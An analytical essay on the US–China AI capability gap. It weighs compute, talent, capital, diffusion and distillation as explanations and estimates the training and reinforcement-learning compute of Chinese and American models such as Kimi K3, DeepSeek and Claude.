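# Observations that would discriminate between explanations of the US–China AI gap

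## The gap, its five explanations and how an observation can tell them apart

The United States and China produce most of the world's strongest AI models, and on most measures the American ones lead by months. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) keep releasing models that match what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offered earlier. The capability gap is how many months earlier an American model reached the performance of the best current Chinese model.

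Observers disagree about what causes the gap. Some point to a shortage of advanced chips, which the US government has tried to keep from Chinese buyers since 2022. Others point to researchers or money. A separate dispute is over why the gap is so short despite these handicaps, and the proposed explanations are the spread of research methods and the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. The answer matters for policy because export controls are holding Chinese developers back if chips are the limit, but if the limit is skill or money, the controls cost American chipmakers a market and change little else.

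### How large the gap is

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American companies made every frontier model, meaning the best available at the time, during that period.

These figures are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score per model. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and each model has a capability C. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Epoch estimates D, a and C jointly from models' actual scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026)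 prefers this method to a plain average because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and relies less on hand-chosen weights.

There are two ways to convert a gap in scores into months. The first is to compare release dates. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scores 157.33 in Epoch AI's table of 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scores just below it at 156.22, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scores just above it at 158.55. American models therefore passed Kimi K3's level between those two dates, 4.4 to 5.3 months before Moonshot reached it. The second way is to draw a line through the scores of successive record-holders. This line has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. It was about six points above Kimi K3's score when the model was released, which is equivalent to 5.2 months.

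The two methods' estimates are less certain than their agreement suggests. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 is 154.74 to 159.70, which on the same line corresponds to lags of roughly seven to three months. The gap is also shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one. By 1 September, with no better Chinese model in the table, Kimi K3's level was almost six months old. The conversion between points and months varies too. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download and run) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months.

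The choice of tests makes a bigger difference than any of this. On a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and Chinese developers do well on both. The gap looks even smaller when the public judges. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, called the gap "effectively closed" based on the Arena, a website that turns people's votes between competing models' answers into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, a lead of 39 points or 2.7%, up from five points in February 2025.

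That percentage is close to meaningless because chess-style ratings have no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the same lead to 1.6%. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Stanford HAI also reports a criticism that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Its figure is good evidence that ordinary users would notice little difference, but weak evidence about hard tasks.

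The newest percentage comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. It put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. Converting 3% into months requires knowing when an American model stood 3% lower.

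Estimates in months are further apart. Before Kimi K3, the usual range was six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and in April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded to Kimi K3 with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In China Daily, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. By November, estimates were longer again. The China analyst Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, without giving a method, and the headline above Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a possible lag of up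 to nine months.

The best figure for the gap in the summer of 2026 from a broad measure with a published method is four and a half to six months. It covers only released models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back other models. If so, the true gap is longer than the index implies, unless Chinese companies hold back just as much.

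### The chip controls since 2022

Training and running a large model takes compute, the calculating capacity that specialised chips provide. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips. The US government began restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and of advanced AI chips in 2022, and it tightened the chip rules in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A January 2025 plan to cap chip exports to most other countries was dropped after the change of president. Egypt Independent reported that the controls kept Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips from Chinese companies, and that China's own chipmakers could not make enough chips, partly because the equipment restrictions limit their output.

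Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described two ways that Chinese developers get around the US chip controls in its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*. One is smuggling. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The other is to use chips in foreign data centers, which was legal because the law covered chip sales but not remote access. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that route, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. New restrictions followed on 19 November 2026. Beijing adds its own limits because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. A developer's compute therefore depends on its contacts abroad and on two governments, and an outsider cannot work it out from the rules.

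### Five explanations

The compute-constraint explanation is that Chinese developers trail because they cannot get enough advanced chips. Anthropic states it most plainly, crediting Chinese labs with "world-class talent" and writing that "it is compute constraints that limit their ability to keep up". Anthropic competes with those labs and campaigns for tighter controls, so its claim needs support from people without that interest. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs work with ten to a hundred times as much compute, though an engineer at a trailing company also has a motive to blame the chips. Wang estimates that the US has about seven times as much compute as China. Writers often mix ratios between companies with ratios between countries, but the two need not agree.

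The talent explanation is that Chinese developers trail because American ones have more or better researchers. Hardly anyone relies on it alone. Wang treats it as part of the cause, arguing that American labs use their revenue to attract much of the world's talent, including many researchers from China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with little compute can compete, makes the best case for it. The essay says that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a difference of about two to one even after adjusting for prices, and that the companies that pay most "probably have the best talent". It still ranks compute first. As evidence against the talent explanation, the AI Index, as summarised in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*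 (2026), reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and that China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. But a falling inflow does not remove the people who came earlier, and citations do not measure skill at building very large models.

Under the capital explanation, Chinese developers trail because they have less money to spend, whatever chips are available. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan named limited access to "large-scale compute and capital" among the reasons for China's approach to AI, so he holds both this view and the compute view. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 with the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to spend over three years. The American figure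 is about nine times as large per company per year. Caixin Global's summary puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at 23 times the Chinese figure, though private investment excludes the Chinese state's own funds. These figures don't separate the effect of money from the effect of chips, because a company that is not allowed to buy the best chips will also spend less on them.

Diffusion is the spread of methods between developers through papers, open models, staff moves and conversation. Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of the organisation Future Shift Labs, told NDTV after the release of Kimi K3 that breakthroughs were "diffusing far more quickly" than a year earlier. Epoch AI's essay cites two good precedents. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several labs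 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. But American labs also learn methods from Chinese papers. Copying also takes time, because a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the rival would make further progress.

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It regards distillation and leaks in the chip controls as the two reasons these labs have stayed close to US labs. Epoch AI's essay gives a weak guess that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

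| Explanation | What it accounts for | What one would expect if it is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compute constraint | Why there is a gap | With more chips and the same staff, a Chinese developer catches up |
| Talent | Why there is a gap | Results follow researchers when they change employer, and extra chips help little |
| Capital | Why there is a gap | Chips on open sale find few Chinese buyers until new funding arrives |
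| Diffusion | Why the gap is small | The gap widens when American developers publish less, even if their models stay open to all users |
| Distillation | Why the gap is small | The gap widens when American developers cut off access to their models, even if they go on publishing |

### How the explanations combine

A shortage of chips, talent or money can create a gap. Diffusion and distillation can only narrow an existing one, because a developer that was not behind would have little to copy, and one that only copied would never overtake the model it copied from. It is therefore consistent to believe, as Anthropic does, that chips cause the gap and that distillation keeps it small.

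These forces cancel, so distillation can hide a chip shortage that the length of the gap alone will never reveal. Suppose a developer has a tenth of its rival's compute, but distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of four. (The factor is invented, though it is near Epoch's guess.) That developer would perform like one that has two-fifths of the rival's compute and doesn't distill. Both would show the same capability gap, but a successful ban on distillation would hurt the first badly and not affect the second.

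The causes also affect one another. Companies need money to buy chips or rent them abroad, so a lack of funds can look like a lack of chips. Chips also attract researchers, and Wang notes that Chinese researchers go to America partly for the compute. Researchers need chips to make discoveries too, because most of the compute that AI companies buy goes into experiments. A team with few chips will therefore find fewer new methods and may look less talented than it is. Anthropic adds that even distillation requires some minimum amount of compute. Because the causes are so linked, it is more useful to ask how much the gap would change if one input changed and the rest stayed the same than to ask which explanation is true.

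### What an observation is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the worth of an observation. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying one's earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A reader who thinks chips and talent are equally likely to be the main cause of the gap starts with odds of 1 to 1. All the probabilities in the two examples below are invented.

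In the first example, the best American model beats the best Chinese one on a new benchmark. This result had a probability of 0.95 if chips are the main cause of the gap and 0.90 if talent is. The ratio is about 1.06, so the reader's belief in chips rises only from 50% to 51%. The shift is small because the American model was likely to win under either explanation. Ten independent results of this sort would multiply to a ratio of only about 1.7. Ten articles that quote the same executive on the chip shortage count as one observation, because they all rely on the same source.

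In the second example, a Chinese developer rents a large cluster of advanced chips abroad, keeps the same research staff, and closes most of its gap within six months. This outcome has a probability of 0.60 under the compute-constraint explanation but only 0.05 under the talent explanation, because the same people should have gone on producing the same results. The ratio is 12, which raises belief in the compute-constraint explanation from 50% to 92%. Most of that rise comes from the 0.05, since an observation that fits one explanation well is strong evidence for it only if a rival explanation makes the observation improbable.

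A ratio compares only two explanations at a time. The rented cluster distinguishes the chip explanation from the talent explanation very well, but it barely distinguishes chips from money, because renting a cluster takes money.

### Confounding, and predictions in advance

Suppose the developer in the second example also hired 30 researchers from an American company during those six months. Its improvement is then much more likely under the talent explanation, say 0.40 instead of 0.05. The ratio falls from 12 to 1.5, and belief in the chip explanation ends at 60%. This is an example of confounding, in which something else changed along with the supposed cause and could have produced the same result.

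In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, DeepSeek-R1 reached a level in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1 had passed only five weeks earlier, a far shorter lag than the four-month minimum in Epoch's older calculation. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI points out in its essay that this technique improved efficiency much more than most innovations do, at a time when every lab was still learning to use it. A new method can narrow the gap for a while whatever the supply of chips, so the short lag doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering.

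In a second case, which is still unresolved, scaling01 found that Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some point between August and October 2025. Distillation would explain this, as would the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead, or heavy use of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its success) on the kinds of task in the index. The comparison also rests on the two fastest Chinese labs, which may have had a lucky year. Even without any change in China, the measured gap can shrink if American companies delay their releases.

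Developers' aims are a confounder too. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than raw capability, including efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. A company that prefers a cheap model to the best one will trail at the frontier even if it has plenty of chips, staff and money. But it may prefer cheap models because it lacks chips. The cleanest evidence comes from cases where one input changed and the others did not, or from comparisons between Chinese developers, who share a government and a capital market but differ in their access to compute.

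Even good evidence loses its value if people decide what it means only after seeing it, because the five explanations can be made to fit almost any result. Someone who believes in the chip shortage can attribute a strong Chinese model to distillation and a weak one to export controls. Writing the prediction down first, with the measure, the date and the result that would count against it, prevents this. For data that are already public, the next best approach is to derive the prediction from the explanation's definition before looking at the number, and to check what its proponents had committed to in print.

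Few people have made specific predictions about the gap. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI judged it unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Kimi K3 arrived three months later, with a lag below the seven-month average but within the earlier range of four to 14 months. Epoch did not define "much", so it is unclear whether this counts against its forecast. Anthropic wrote in May that prompt action against chip leaks and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That can be checked if governments act, but a lead of that size would not show which of the two measures had worked. scaling01 made a more specific forecast that Chinese models should reach a score of 161 on Epoch's index around 7 March 2027, with a 90% band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. But this forecast extends a trend, and all five explanations are compatible with the trend continuing. It would test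 the compute-constraint explanation only if someone who holds that view said beforehand how late the score will arrive if the supply of chips falls.

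## Training compute of Chinese models, from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Many Chinese developers publish a model's size and the amount of text they trained it on, which lets outsiders estimate the training compute. If a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, their training runs should be smaller than American ones, but their models should score about as well as other models of the same age and compute. A lack of money would also make the runs smaller, so the estimate cannot distinguish it from a lack of chips. If American developers have better researchers, Chinese models should score worse than their compute would suggest. Diffusion and distillation should make Chinese models score better than their compute would suggest, because a developer that borrows methods or outputs gets part of its result without using its own compute.

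The most informative number is therefore the capability residual, which is how far a model scores above or below what its training compute would predict. For a model with score C, training compute F and release date t, the residual is

r = C − (a + b × log10 F + c × t)

Here b is the number of points added by a tenfold increase in training compute, c is the number added by a year of better methods at constant compute, and a sets the starting level. An analyst would estimate all three from a large set of models. The formula includes the date because methods improve, so a model released later should need less compute to reach the same score. A Chinese model should therefore need somewhat less compute to match an American model released five months earlier.

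### Estimating the compute of a training run

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Applying one parameter to one token takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

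training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In recent Chinese models, these are a small part of the total because the models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Each of Kimi K3's 93 layers except one has 896 experts, of which 16 are chosen for each token, plus two more that handle every token. Its compute per token depends on only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

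DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model has 37 billion active parameters and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported that this stage took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The FLOP estimate and the chip-hours imply 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. That is about 23% of the peak rate that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses for H800s in the low-precision number format DeepSeek chose. The paper assumes that developers achieve 15% to 35% of the peak in this kind of training, so the chip-hours are consistent with the formula's estimate.

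Kimi K2 was released in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which gives an estimate of 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. This is slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3 half a year earlier.

Kimi K3's compute is less certain because the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't give the number of training tokens. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, which means 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. If Moonshot used the same number of tokens as for K2, the total is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If it kept K2's ratio of about 480 tokens per active parameter, it used 50 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The total could lie outside this range, but K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

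DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Training it therefore took 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, less than half of K3's figure. The table assumes the same range of token counts for both models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
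| DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 15.5 to 50 trillion (assumed) | 4.6 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5 to 50 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

These totals are somewhat too low because the formula leaves out reinforcement learning and the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Estimates made before a developer publishes its details can be much further off. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, put K3's active parameters at about 50 billion before Moonshot released the weights, which would have halved the estimate of K3's compute.

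On these figures, the compute behind the best-documented Chinese models barely changed between R1 and K2, then grew three- to tenfold between K2 and K3. Moonshot made this increase deliberately. In its technical report on K3, as summarised in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it argues that makers of open models had improved what happens after initial training but had mostly stayed near one trillion parameters. If that continued, Moonshot argues, they would converge with one another while the strongest closed models pulled further ahead. K3 then scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 51.1 for the next open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. K3's lead after a larger training run fits the view that scores follow compute, although K3 also used new methods.

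### Anthropic's disclosure about Claude

American companies publish less about their training runs. OpenAI has not disclosed the parameters or training tokens of o1, which R1 matched five weeks later, so nobody outside the company can calculate R1's residual relative to it. For years, outsiders guessed at such figures, and their guesses tended to be high.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who had just published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further remark that many models "used considerably less"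 and cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic wants regulators to lower the training-compute threshold for their rules from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under the rules. This suggests that some Claude models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, as Kimi K3 probably was.

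The disclosure weakens a simple argument for the compute-constraint explanation, that American models are better because American companies train them with vastly more compute. A Claude model at the 10^26 limit used about 33 times as much compute as Kimi K2, but only three to ten times as much as Kimi K3. Models well below the limit may have used no more than K3 did. Lin Junyang's claim that American labs have ten to a hundred times as much compute was about their total compute. The claim therefore cannot describe the final training runs of most Claude models relative to K3's.

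The word "most" leaves room for much larger runs. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could exceed 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. He uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5, which would be ten to 30 times K3's compute. Fable 5 scored 59.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, 2.8 points more than K3. For the smaller Claude Opus 4 models, Nesov now guesses about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, or 7 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.7, so if these guesses are right, K3 beat it with between a seventh and a half of the compute. But the Claude compute figures are one commenter's guesses, and Chinese models do better on the Artificial Analysis index than on Epoch's.

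### Is Kimi K3's residual positive or negative?

American training compute is so uncertain that K3's score could be above or below what its compute predicts. When Moonshot released K3, the line through the record-holders on Epoch's index was about six points above K3's score. Suppose that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points (an invented slope). Compute would then fully explain the six-point lead of an American model on that line if the model used about four times as much compute as K3, because 10 × log10 4 is about six. K3 did better than its compute predicts if the American model used more than that, and worse if it used less.

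The results for a K3 run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP are:

| Compute of the American model | Ratio to K3 | K3's residual relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 | −4 points |
| 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 | +1 point |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 15 | +6 points |

If the right comparison for K3 is a Claude model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot got less out of its compute than Anthropic did, as the talent explanation predicts. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, but admits that Anthropic cannot see their data. Someone who believed before December that leading American models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP or more would instead have concluded that K3 was remarkably efficient, and would have looked to distillation, diffusion or unusual skill to explain it.

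The slope matters as much as the compute. The break-even ratio falls from four to two if a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, and rises to 16 if it adds five. Using K3's residual as evidence therefore requires K3's token count, the compute of at least one American model of the same date, and a slope estimated from models with known compute. Anthropic's disclosure gives only an upper limit on the American compute, which lowers the estimate of K3's residual but does not settle whether the residual is above zero.

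### Most research compute goes into experiments

Even exact figures for final runs would leave out most of the compute a developer uses. Before the final run, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that the company never releases. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 covered only the official training run, as its report stated, and excluded earlier research and experiments.

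Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much the final runs account for. Zhipu and the smaller developer MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu took the training compute of each company's released models and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

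Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak rate that the run achieves. The analysis assumed H800 chips at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and repeated the calculation with thousands of random values for utilisation and price to test how much the result could vary. It then compared the estimates for the two companies with an earlier one for OpenAI.

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
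|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Comparing only final training runs would understate OpenAI's advantage. OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research compute overall. For Zhipu, the ratios are 18 and 23. The Chinese companies' figures also cover later periods than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's spending was growing fast, so ratios for the same months would be larger.

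These shares are rough. Zhipu's total includes only payments to outside providers, not the cost of its own hardware. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes the research spending behind those models. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a company that spent 10% of its budget on final runs would perform 18% of its operations in them, and most of its compute would still go elsewhere.

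Anthropic's spending suggests that the pattern still holds in 2026. At Denain and Wu's prices and utilisation, a run at the limit of 10^26 FLOP costs about $120 million to $560 million. According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. Such a run would have cost 1% to 6% of that. Much of the rest went to serving customers, but what remained for research could have paid for far more than one such run.

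This affects how to interpret the disclosure about Claude, because a company with more chips for experiments can train a better model in a final run no larger than its rival's. Its compute advantage then looks like greater efficiency. This is consistent with McCandlish's remarks that recent gains came largely from algorithms and that compute remains an important basis for research. A low residual for a Chinese model is therefore only weak evidence for the talent explanation. Final runs of similar size don't count against the compute-constraint explanation unless the developers also had similar amounts of compute for research.

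The split between experiments and final training runs could in principle show how much a company learns from others. Denain and Wu reason that a developer behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final runs, because leading companies have already found out what works and it can skip many experiments. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of large-scale distillation. Zhipu's 12.3% does not, since it is close to OpenAI's share. The test is too weak to change anyone's mind, because it covers only three companies and MiniMax's result depends on one family of video models. Even a clear result would not show whether the savings came from published methods or copied outputs.

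### Moonshot's claim of a 2.5-fold gain

Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods improved its "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5-fold over K2, meaning that K2's methods would have needed 2.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. If so, K3's training run of 1.0 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP was equivalent to 2.4 to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP with K2's methods, or eight to 26 times K2's training compute. The larger run accounts for a factor of 3.2 to 10.5 and better methods for a factor of 2.5, so extra compute contributed more than efficiency to the step from K2 to K3, even at the low end of the range.

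Moonshot attributes the gain to several changes:

- Three-quarters of K3's attention layers, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another, keep a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones.
- Each layer can draw on the outputs of earlier groups of layers instead of receiving only a running total.
- The model chooses from more experts while using a smaller fraction of them for each token.
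- Moonshot also refined its training methods and data.

*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports separate evidence for the second of these changes. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, a model with this feature matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute, a 1.25-fold gain. If the gains multiply, the other changes together must account for a further factor of two. This is plausible, but the headline figures for the new attention layers do little to establish it. In an experimental model, the layers cut memory use by up to 75% and raised output speed up to sixfold on inputs of a million tokens, but these figures measure savings in running a model on very long texts, not in training it.

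An efficiency multiplier also depends on the scale at which a developer measures it. Many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which using experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A 2.5-fold gain measured on small test models could be larger or smaller in the full run.

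A proper test would be to train models of K2's and K3's designs on the same data, at several sizes, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same quality. Outside researchers could test the designs this way because Moonshot has published the weights and much of the code. They could not test the effect of the data without knowing what Moonshot used. Any such effect matters here because better data could come from more careful selection by Moonshot's staff or from text produced by a stronger model.

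Even if the claim is exactly right, it compares Moonshot only with its own earlier work, and American developers were improving too. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 gave American developers about a threefold gain. If both sides improved at similar rates, a 2.5-fold gain kept Moonshot from falling further behind in efficiency but did not raise its residual relative to American models.

### Why a high residual has several possible causes

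If better figures showed that K3 does score well for its compute, skill would be an obvious explanation. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, as saying that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and that this forced it to concentrate on research and efficiency. On this account, the chip shortage raises the residual, because a developer with few chips has more reason to use them efficiently. A high residual is then compatible with the compute-constraint explanation and counts mainly against the view that Chinese researchers are less able.

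Distillation would produce the same residual. With the invented slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, anything that cuts the compute a developer needs to a third adds about five points to its model's score. The residual is calculated from only the score, the compute and the date, so it is the same whether those points come from a clever design or from training on a rival's outputs. The compute the rival spent on its own model isn't counted in the developer's total.

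The spread of published methods and model outputs can also raise the residual, and it does not run only from America to China. Several parts of K3's design build on DeepSeek's published work, including a method for compressing the information the model stores about a text and one for spreading work evenly among experts. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

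Developers also distil their own models, which makes the compute of a single run harder to interpret for both US and Chinese models. Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3 and combined their abilities in the final model, but the formula leaves out the compute for all nine. Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may likewise owe part of its ability to the larger Mythos 5. If so, a figure below 10^26 for Opus could leave out compute that Anthropic spent on Mythos 5, and K3 would look worse compared with Opus than it should.

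A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. Moonshot ran its launch tests with K3 at maximum reasoning effort. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 cost $0.95 per task, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Claude Fable 5 $2.75. These are prices rather than amounts of compute, but some of Fable's lead may come from longer or more expensive answers. Estimating the residual fairly would require comparing models with the same training compute and the same compute per answer. Separating skill from distillation would also require knowing where the training data came from, or seeing how a developer's next model performs after the developer loses access to its rivals' outputs.

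## The scale of reinforcement learning in Chinese models

The pretraining formula leaves out reinforcement learning (RL), and a model's size doesn't show how much RL the developer did. RL also requires chips for running the model as well as for training it. In pretraining, a model trains on text that already exists, but in RL it must first generate attempts, which a program or a second model then scores.

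Many of the tasks are now agentic, meaning the model writes code or searches the web, sees the result and continues. An attempt that runs commands needs a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the commands can do no harm. Sandboxes run on ordinary processors, so they don't take up AI chips, but engineers have to build the tasks and the checks used to score them.

If a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, they should run RL for a short time or on few tasks. The same is true if they lack money, but a lack of money is more likely to limit the number of task environments, because these require spending on staff and ordinary servers rather than scarce chips. Under the distillation explanation, developers should replace part of their RL with training on a stronger model's worked answers, so that their own model doesn't have to find a successful attempt by searching. Under the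 talent explanation, they should use about as much RL compute as American developers but gain less from it.

### How RL compute is counted

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Training on it takes about six, as in pretraining. If u is the number of times that training uses the average token, then

RL compute in FLOP ≈ attempts × tokens per attempt × active parameters × (2 + 6u)

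A developer that trains once on every token it generates has u = 1 and uses eight operations per parameter on each token. Leaving generated tokens out of training lowers u. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, can split a task among several helper models. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, Moonshot kept the helpers fixed during RL and trained only the model that directs them, so the helpers' tokens required two operations per parameter instead of eight.

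The token count has to include what the model reads during an attempt, such as error messages. This formula, like the pretraining one, omits the computation used to compare tokens with one another. The omission matters more here because an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

By this count, generation is only a quarter of the work when u = 1. It still usually takes most of the chip time, because a model writes one token after another and chips stand partly idle while the last long attempts finish. Chips produce far fewer tokens when they have few requests to handle. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for running models, measured this on Kimi K3. A group of chips handling a single request produces about 113 tokens a second, or 423 with a small extra model that predicts upcoming tokens. When the group handles many requests together, each chip produces 2,633.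 Moonshot limits this idle time by pausing generation once a set fraction of attempts is complete and resuming the rest in the next round, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.
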